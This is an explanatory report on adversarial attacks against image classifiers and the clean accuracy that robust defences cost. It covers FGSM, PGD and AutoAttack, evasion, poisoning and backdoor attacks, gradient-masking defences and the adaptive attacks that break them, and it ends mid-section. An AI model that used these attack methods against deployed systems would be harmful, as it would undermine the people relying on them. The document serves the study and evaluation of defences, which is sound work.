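# Robust machine learning and the accuracy it costs

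## What is an adversarial attack, and how is robustness measured?

Robust machine learning is the study of models that keep giving correct answers when someone is trying to make them fail. Machine learning models learn from examples. An image classifier, for instance, learns to label new photographs from many thousands of labelled ones. Many classifiers are very accurate, but an attacker can often make them mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. An adversarial attack is any deliberate attempt to make a model fail or leak information, whether through its inputs or its training data.

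RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, includes for comparison a standard model, meaning one trained in the usual way with no defence. This model correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% under the leaderboard's attack, which may shift each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

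Defended models do much better under attack, but the defence usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images or requires more computing time or money. Quantifying this trade-off requires measuring robustness, which is harder than measuring accuracy because it requires an attack as well as a test set, and a weak attack makes any model look robust.

### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

The usual vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model that has already been trained. Researchers have also done this with physical objects, using printed eyeglass frames to mislead face recognition and black and white stickers to mislead a road sign classifier.

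A poisoning attack alters the data or updates from which a model learns. In a 2008 attack on a spam filter, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. After training on these emails, the filter began to reject legitimate mail. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a chosen label, and the trained model then assigns that label to any image with the patch.

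In a privacy attack, the attacker queries the model to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, to reconstruct training records, or to copy the model. The attack doesn't change the model's answers.

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the harm the attacker intends. Evasion violates integrity because it makes the model give the answer the attacker prefers. Poisoning can do the same for a few chosen inputs, or it can degrade the model for everyone, which violates availability. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters; a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs; and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker does not depend on secrecy.

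NIST (2026) released a draft successor to this taxonomy on 9 November 2026 and invited comments until 18 December, so the text may still change. The draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which are models that take actions such as browsing the web or running software, and adds a separate index of these attacks. It still arranges attacks by stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition has "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs agencies to use the new term.

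### Threat models, norms and the three accuracies

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. For images, the usual threat model is white-box and lets the attacker add a change δ to the image x, as long as the size of δ is within a perturbation budget ε.

Size can mean different things, and two definitions dominate the literature:

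- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

When pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in an image at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Under the usual ℓ2 budget for this dataset, 0.5, an attacker could change every value by about 2.3 steps or a single value by half its range. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. Robustness figures measured under different norms or budgets are therefore not comparable.

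Researchers choose ε so that the correct label should stay the same for every allowed image. This keeps the test fair but excludes most of what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their images without computing perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, calls robustness to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes necessary but not sufficient.

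The rest of this report uses three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which there is a proof that the model's answer stays correct under every allowed change.

Ideally, robustness would be measured as the share of inputs for which no allowed change causes an error. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and infeasible in practice for large models. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on it, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a proof can fail for an input that is in fact safe. The gap between the two is wide for most models, but RobustBench lists a small network, with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%,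 whose robust accuracy is 32.64% and certified accuracy is 32.24%, a gap of 0.4 points.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how an invisible change to an input can have a large effect. It multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the products and a constant b, and chooses class +1 or −1 by the sign of the total. If the correct class is y, the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The larger a positive margin is, the more the total must change to reverse the answer.

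Suppose the attacker may move every input value by up to ε. The most harmful choice is to push each value against its weight: down by ε where the weight supports the correct class, up by ε where it opposes it. Each move lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. No move interferes with another, so the total loss is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 weights of 0.01 each, and an attacker can change each input value by up to ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one value reduces the margin by at most about 0.0003, but changing all 1,000 can reduce it by about 0.31, enough to misclassify an input with a margin of 0.25.

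Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically shifts by about 0.01, about thirty times less than under attack. The effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random changes grows only with its square root. Images have thousands or hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the difference is very large.

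Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this argument and tested it on a linear model (logistic regression) that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% when they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction. This budget is much larger than 8/255, although people could still read the digits.

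### Attacks that follow the gradient

A neural network has no single set of weights to push against. It does have a gradient: for any input, a standard calculation gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss L, the quantity that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the network as if it were linear near the input and took one step of full size:

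x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. On the handwritten digits, with the same budget of a quarter of the range, it made one undefended neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. That explanation has not held up well for deep networks. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and that the network had significantly more kinks in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models, but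 for deep networks it only gives an intuition about why high dimension helps the attacker.

If the network bends along the way, one long step can miss. The obvious remedy is to take many short steps and look at the gradient again each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard test under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

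xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The attack starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ and moves each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back within that limit. The attack repeats this for a fixed number of steps, and the attacker may rerun it from other random starting points. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the original image.

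To check whether PGD misses much stronger adversarial examples, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different adversarial examples but with nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better. The conjecture failed for many later defences, but it has held up reasonably well for their own method. They reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the leaderboard entry for their paper is 44.04% under a much stronger set of attacks.

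### AutoAttack and the RobustBench protocol

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of the failure to two details of PGD. One is the fixed step size α, which strongly affects the result but has to be guessed by the tester. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%, until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant raises its confidence without changing its decisions, and can leave PGD with no gradient to follow. On one published model, Croce and Hein found that almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradients, and measured robustness dropped.

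Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), begins with steps of 2ε to explore the allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, then resumes from the best point so far. They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the best wrong class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Because the loss is a ratio, scaling the scores doesn't change it. Across 43 defended models, the most successful setting of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, while APGD with DLR left 48.53% on the same models. The difference of about six points is due entirely to the stronger attack.

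AutoAttack combines four attacks, none of which needs tuning:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR, which tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients and sends up to 5,000 queries per image.

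Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers this way. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

RobustBench turned this into a common protocol. Croce and colleagues fix the perturbation budgets in advance at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the developers' evaluations. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard reports the lower figure in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. An automatic flag marks entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

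The protocol also restricts which models may enter. A model must have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same output every time for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they keep the rules because no standard test works for models that break them.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

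The restrictions are needed because a defence can appear robust when it has only stopped the attack from finding adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The measured robust accuracy is high, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Random noise inside the model can have a similar effect, because it changes the direction of the gradient on every run.

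An attacker who knows about such a defence can work around it. One method runs the model unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation for the component that obscures the gradient when computing the gradient. Another averages the gradient over many random runs, and a third builds the adversarial example on a similar, undefended model and then uses it against the defended one. These are adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

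The RobustBench entry for k-winners-take-all shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. This defence keeps only the k largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. The set of winners changes abruptly as the input changes, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. The listed model's accuracy is 79.28% on clean inputs and 18.50% under AutoAttack. One more run of APGD and thirty restarts of Square Attack lowered this to 7.40%, which shows that AutoAttack had overstated the model's robustness by more than a factor of two. The leaderboard also cites an adaptive evaluation with a result of 0.16%, but that was on a different model with the same defence, so the figure is not directly comparable with the other two.

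The problem also affects models near the top of the table. On the April 2026 leaderboard, the second-place model, from 2024, had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% once testers replaced its unusual component with an approximation in the gradient calculation. That correction put it behind the top entry, which has 73.71%. Another model with the same component fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. A third, built on top of an existing robust network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers transferred attacks from that network. Differences of a point or two between leading models deserve little weight unless testers have attacked each model adaptively.

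### How far to trust an evaluation

Some critics instead consider the standard test too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. An operator who could screen inputs with such a detector would stop most of these attacks before they reached the classifier.

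The objection is fair for attackers who run AutoAttack off the shelf. It is weaker for an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to fool it and the classifier at once. Vassilev and colleagues point to earlier work that bypassed ten detection methods, and to a later result that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them robustly. Detectors therefore need adaptive testing, as classifiers do.

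Their view of the field in 2025 is bleak. They write that both evasion and poisoning lack reliable benchmarks, and that published results routinely can't be compared because they use different assumptions and methods. This seems too severe for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, where RobustBench has supplied common rules since 2020, but it fits most other settings. Their second complaint, which applies everywhere, is that developers should try hard to break their own defences, but few do so thoroughly because the work is slow and difficult. They add that many defences that looked powerful were soon broken by attacks their developers had not foreseen. One group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each.

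Vassilev and colleagues also want developers to report accuracy and robustness together, as a point on a graph with one on each axis. If a new defence gains robustness but loses clean accuracy, the graph alone can't show whether it is an improvement. Someone has to decide whether the added robustness justifies the lost accuracy.

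## How much accuracy does robustness cost, and when is it worth paying?

Developers of robust image classifiers usually publish a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy. To work out how much clean accuracy the defence lost, readers also need a standard model's accuracy on the same images. If the robust model's clean accuracy is 84%, the loss is 2 percentage points when the standard model reaches 86%, but 10 points when it reaches 94%.

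*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the accuracy lost to robustness for 186 robust models on RobustBench. The models are in four tracks, each with its own dataset and perturbation budget. For each model, Bunzel subtracted a standard model's accuracy from the robust model's clean accuracy, so a negative result is a loss. The standard accuracies came from Papers with Code (a site that collected published results), public model libraries and the papers that introduced each architecture.

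Two of Bunzel's baselines matter most. One is the best standard model of any kind, which a user with a free choice could have used instead. The other is a standard model with the same architecture (arrangement of layers) as the robust model, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the defence.

| Track | Robust models | Mean gap to best standard model | Mean gap to matched architecture | Gap to best, ten most robust models only |
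|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ perturbation budget, the average robust model is about 12 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the best standard model, and about eight points less accurate than a standard model of similar design. The ℓ2 track has the smallest accuracy losses, which fits its weaker budget.

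The averages are a poor measure of how much accuracy a good defence loses now, because they count every entry since 2018 equally. The small certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy is included, although it trails the best standard model by almost 55 points. Other entries have lost nearly all their robustness to stronger attacks. Among the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, the loss is about half the average. The corresponding losses on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are still 21 and 13 points.

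### How reliable are the gaps?

*VanillaBench* is a single-author preprint. Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these are proxies, related networks used because the exact one had no published accuracy. With only exact matches, the mean gaps range from −4.0 points (CIFAR-10, ℓ2) to −14.0 (CIFAR-100).

The CIFAR-100 figure of −17.5 also seems to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts one robust network with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies that the proxy scores 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same accuracy for that proxy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. On CIFAR-100, a standard network from the proxy's family reaches 80.75%, and the best standard model of any kind reaches 96.08%. The largest gap in the track, −34.48 for a model with 60.86% accuracy, implies the same 95.34% reference. The exact-match figure of −14.0 is therefore safer,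 although it rests on only ten models.

Some figure captions contradict the tables. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model has at most 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the table is 87.49%. RobustBench's own entries match the tables rather than the captions.

Bunzel also tried to exclude standard models that had learned from additional data, since most of the robust models had none. But the filter did not change the best reference on any track, even ImageNet, where the best model (91.0%) had learned from very large collections of web images. Part of the gap between the robust models and the best model therefore comes from differences in training data and size rather than from a defence.

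### The highest scores

In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the leading CIFAR-10 model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, the leading model has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, so it misclassifies about a quarter of the images without an attack and more than half under attack.

For ImageNet, Bunzel cites a leaderboard model with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust figure is probably a little high, because the model uses MeanSparse, an add-on to an already robust network. On both CIFAR leaderboards, the robust accuracy of models with MeanSparse fell two to three points once testers adapted the attack to it.

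Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported considerably better ImageNet results at the same budget. Their network, with a billion parameters and more than a billion training images, reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is higher than the median standard model's 82.6% but 7.1 points below that of the best standard model. Bunzel, who considered only leaderboard entries, concluded that no robust ImageNet model matches even the median.

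Small differences between ImageNet scores mean little, because AutoAttack takes a lot of compute and testers often run it on only a sample of images. Wang and colleagues used 5,000. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust networks on 1,000 images. The best, a Swin-L, scored 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack, while Wang and colleagues list what appears to be the same network at 78.9% and 59.6%. Sampling 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 1.5 points.

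Newer work has changed these rankings little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a preprint from June, lists the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The most recent RobustBench entries date from 2024, so the rankings may have stayed the same partly because few models have been submitted since.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image, smooth it with an edge-preserving filter, and pass it to an adversarially trained network. They claim second place on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. In one of their smaller networks, the preprocessing raised robust accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.1 points. But an attack that averages over the random noise cut robust accuracy to 62.36%, erasing more than half of the apparent gain. RobustBench's rules also exclude randomised models like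 this one.

### Three prices for one network

The measured loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on the standard model chosen for comparison. A robust version of WideResNet-28-10, a mid-sized network common in this research, has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is 2.3 points below RobustBench's own standard version (94.78%), 3.6 points below Bunzel's reference for the architecture (96.0%), and 7.1 points below the best standard model of any kind (99.5%).

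A company whose cameras can only run a network of this size should compare versions of this network. A company that can run any model should compare the robust model with the best alternative, because that is what it would otherwise use.

Whether the robust model is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. Let s be the standard model's clean accuracy, c the robust model's clean accuracy and r its robust accuracy. Suppose that an attacker alters a share p of all inputs and that the standard model gets every altered input wrong. The two models' overall accuracies are then

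standard: (1 − p) · s

robust: (1 − p) · c + p · r

and they are equal when

p = (s − c) / (s − c + r).

Below this break-even share the standard model makes fewer mistakes, and above it the robust model does.

| Standard model used as baseline | Its clean accuracy | Cost of robustness | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 2.34 points | 3.4% |
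| Bunzel's reference for WideResNet-28-10 | 96.0% | 3.56 points | 5.0% |
| Best standard model of any kind | 99.5% | 7.06 points | 9.5% |

For example, suppose an attacker has altered 336 of 10,000 images. RobustBench's standard model classifies about 9,160 images correctly, all of them unaltered. The robust model correctly classifies about 8,933 unaltered images and 226 altered ones, for about the same total.

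The calculation depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that all errors do equal harm. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the three break-even shares fall to roughly 0.35%, 0.5% and 1.0%. This may be more realistic for a system that guards a bank account, and robustness is then worth the lost accuracy even when attacks are rare. For a photo album, the original figures probably fit better.

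It also assumes that every attack is worst-case within the budget and that the standard model always fails under attack. RobustBench measured 0% for its own standard model, but we are assuming the same figure for the 99.5% model. Under weaker attacks, both models would answer correctly more often, and the break-even share could move either way.

The share of inputs that are attacks may also depend on the model. Attackers may send more altered inputs once they learn that a system is easy to fool, and may send fewer after it is defended. A rate measured before a defence is in place is therefore only a rough guide to the rate afterwards.

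The 3.4% figure is also favourable to the robust model because that model trained on 20 million additional synthetic images. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained standard and robust versions of WideResNet-28-10 with the same recipe. Clean accuracy was 95.37% for the standard version and 86.40% for the robust one, which kept 45.09% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The break-even share for this pair is 16.6%, but the true figure is probably higher because AutoAttack is stronger than their test.

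Robustness also reduces clean accuracy more on harder tasks. For CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 from the same paper as the CIFAR-10 version, with 72.58% clean and 38.77% robust accuracy. Against Bunzel's reference of 80.75% for the architecture, the break-even share is about 17%, compared with 5.0% on CIFAR-10, because the robust model loses more accuracy on clean images and gains less under attack.

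### Choosing a point on the Pareto front

Bunzel declines to combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, arguing that any single score hides information. Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST taxonomy, treat the trade-off as a choice among several goals and use the idea of a Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If only these two measures matter, a model off the front is a poor choice whatever the user's priorities. The right choice among the models on the front depends on what the system is for.

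Only three of the 99 entries on the April 2026 CIFAR-10 leaderboard are on the Pareto front for clean and robust accuracy, using each model's best known robust accuracy. One is the leader, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The other two mix the outputs of a standard network and a robust one. One reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust, and the other 95.23% and 68.06%. The standard WideResNet-28-10 is not on the front, because both mixed classifiers beat its 94.78% clean accuracy. The mixed classifiers are also much larger than the standard network, which a graph of the two accuracies doesn't show.

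We can also use the break-even formula to choose among these models. If the standard model with 99.5% clean accuracy fails on every attacked image, it is still the best choice when attackers alter fewer than about 6% of inputs. Between about 6% and 27%, the mixed classifier with 69.71% robust accuracy is best, and above that range the leaderboard's top model is best.

A developer can also move along the front by changing the budget used in training. Hou and Liu trained WideResNet-28-10 at five budgets. The table shows each version's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and under attacks of 8/255. It also shows what share of inputs must be attacked for each version to have the highest overall accuracy.

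| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 | Best version when attackers alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.37% | 0.00% | less than 4.7% of inputs |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 14.12% | 4.7% to 9.3% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 28.29% | 9.3% to 16.7% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 39.79% | 16.7% to 46% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 45.09% | more than 46% |

The last step, from 4/255 to 8/255, is the hardest to justify. It lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 5.3 points, so it improves overall accuracy only if nearly half of all inputs or more are attacks. Few systems are attacked that often, even though 8/255 is the standard research setting. A lighter defence, at 1/255, lowers clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. These thresholds come from one set of training runs and a fairly weak attack, so their general pattern is more reliable than their exact values.

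Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes the expected attack budget as an additional input and adjusts to it. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 94.56% on clean images and 46.63% at 8/255, about as good as the best specialised version in each case. However, the operator must choose the setting, usually without knowing which inputs an attacker has altered, and would need a reliable attack detector to get both figures at once. The approach did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, where it reached 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a version trained specially for that budget.

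European law will soon limit this choice for some systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

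### Do real attackers use small perturbations?

All these break-even shares concern attacks that keep the change to every pixel within the budget. There is little evidence that attackers outside research work this way. Researchers' stickers and eyeglass frames changed small areas a lot rather than every pixel slightly, and the real phishing attackers that Vassilev and colleagues describe simply edited their images.

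The phishing study also provides a rare count of attacks in the field. About 2.2% of its images were adversarial, which is below even the lowest of the three WideResNet-28-10 break-even shares. But the study covered only images the detector was uncertain about, so the share among all inputs could be quite different. A defence against small perturbations also might not help with a cropped or blurred logo. If robust and standard models fail equally often on such images, the robust model never reaches break-even, however common the attacks are.

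Attackers may also use less than the full budget. In Hou and Liu's results, the version trained at 8/255 keeps 82.57% accuracy under attacks of 1/255, but the standard version still keeps 50.41%, so the advantage is smaller and the break-even share rises from 16.6% to about 22%. Under attacks of 2/255, the robust version keeps 78.13% while the standard one falls to 5.44%, and the break-even share drops to 11%. This defence is therefore more valuable against attacks of 2/255 than against full-strength attacks.

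A model trained against small perturbations might also learn to see more as people do and cope better with unfamiliar inputs. To test part of this idea, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for instance. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels.

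Each of the four robust networks agreed with individual participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to set it against another network. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices with at least 85% accuracy. The networks' scores are less bad than they look, because two networks that always give opposite answers to a two-way question must average exactly 50%, whatever participants choose. The experiment also showed that none of the four was clearly ahead of the others.

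Reznik and colleagues avoided much of this problem in a further test, which showed the pictures to 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make them. These networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to be hard for robust networks, so the gap on ordinary photographs may be smaller. Even so, the result is good evidence that high robust accuracy within a small budget does not give a model human-like judgement beyond that budget.

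### Some classes lose more than others

An average loss of a few points can hide much larger losses on some kinds of input. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 93% on automobiles but 65% on cats, and its robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 67% on automobiles but 17% on cats. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, and the researchers found no comparable disparity in standard models on clean images.

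The break-even share therefore differs from class to class. Suppose a standard model correctly labels 97% of automobiles and 85% of cats. For automobiles, the robust model loses 4 points on unaltered images and gains 67 under attack, so it breaks even when attackers alter about 6% of the images. For cats, it loses 20 points and gains 17, so it breaks even at 54%. A user who cares mostly about cats would be better off with the standard model in almost any realistic setting, even if the overall average favours the robust one.

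This pattern is a technical nuisance when the classes are animals and vehicles, but with faces or medical scans it could mean that one group of people gets most of the additional errors while another gets most of the protection. CIFAR-10 cannot show whether that happens, so developers of such systems need to measure clean and robust accuracy separately for each group.

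## Must a robust model be less accurate?

The leading robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, while the best standard model misclassifies 0.5%. This gap could have several causes. Perhaps no classifier can match the best standard model on these images and also withstand attacks. Perhaps a better robust classifier exists, but developers have too few images to find it. Or perhaps they have enough images, but their training methods produce models that are less accurate than they could be. Developers can address a shortage of data or a poor training method, but not a limit set by the images themselves.

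Researchers have offered proofs for each of these explanations. Nearly all the proofs concern artificial data simple enough for exact calculation, and much of the disagreement is about whether the results also hold for photographs.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which robustness provably reduces accuracy. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one reliable feature, which equals the correct class y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

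Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.87% of the time. If p is 0.95, the reliable feature alone is right 95% of the time. A standard classifier therefore does best by relying on the weak features.

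Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.06. Moving each weak feature this far against the correct class shifts its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the sign of their average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

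One might hope to combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is impossible. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

against an attacker with a budget of 2η or more. For p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which the reliable feature achieves by itself. The last four points of clean accuracy lower the ceiling on robust accuracy by 76 points. By the break-even calculation of the previous section, they are worth having only if attackers alter fewer than 5% of inputs.

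### Why no classifier escapes the limit

The proof depends on the fact that attacked weak features look exactly like the weak features of the other class. Let α be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose reliable feature is correct, and β its error rate on clean inputs whose reliable feature is wrong. Its overall error rate on clean inputs is at most δ, so

pα + (1 − p)β ≤ δ.

With probability p, an attacked input's reliable feature points to the true class while its weak features point to the other one. A clean input from the other class looks the same when its reliable feature is wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so it classifies the attacked input correctly only as often as it misclassifies the clean one, which is β of the time.

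If the reliable feature is wrong, everything about the attacked input points to the other class. The classifier then names the true class only α of the time. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

pβ + (1 − p)α.

The condition on clean error limits β to (δ − pα)/(1 − p). Substituting this gives at most

δp/(1 − p) − α(p² − (1 − p)²)/(1 − p).

Since p is at least one half, the subtracted term is never negative, and dropping it leaves the stated limit.

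When the reliable feature and the weak features disagree, the classifier's prediction can follow only one or the other. On clean data, a disagreement almost always means that the reliable feature is wrong, but under attack it almost always means that someone has altered the weak features.

The argument holds for any classifier, however it was trained, even with unlimited data. It is weaker as an argument about photographs, because people still recognize the object in a photograph after an invisible perturbation. In the artificial problem, even a person who knew the data perfectly would misclassify the attacked inputs if they didn't know about the attack.

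Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in simple image classifiers. A linear model that separates handwritten 5s from 7s gave weight even to pixels with little connection to the class. When they trained the same kind of model on only the well-correlated pixels, it became robust without adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss. Adding each further group of pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness. On CIFAR-10, their standard network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255.

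### Do photographs contain brittle but useful features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for weak features of this kind in real images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class y, so that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each input in the most harmful way the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful on clean inputs but loses this correlation under attack.

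Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. For their main experiment they built a training set in which only non-robust features should predict the labels:

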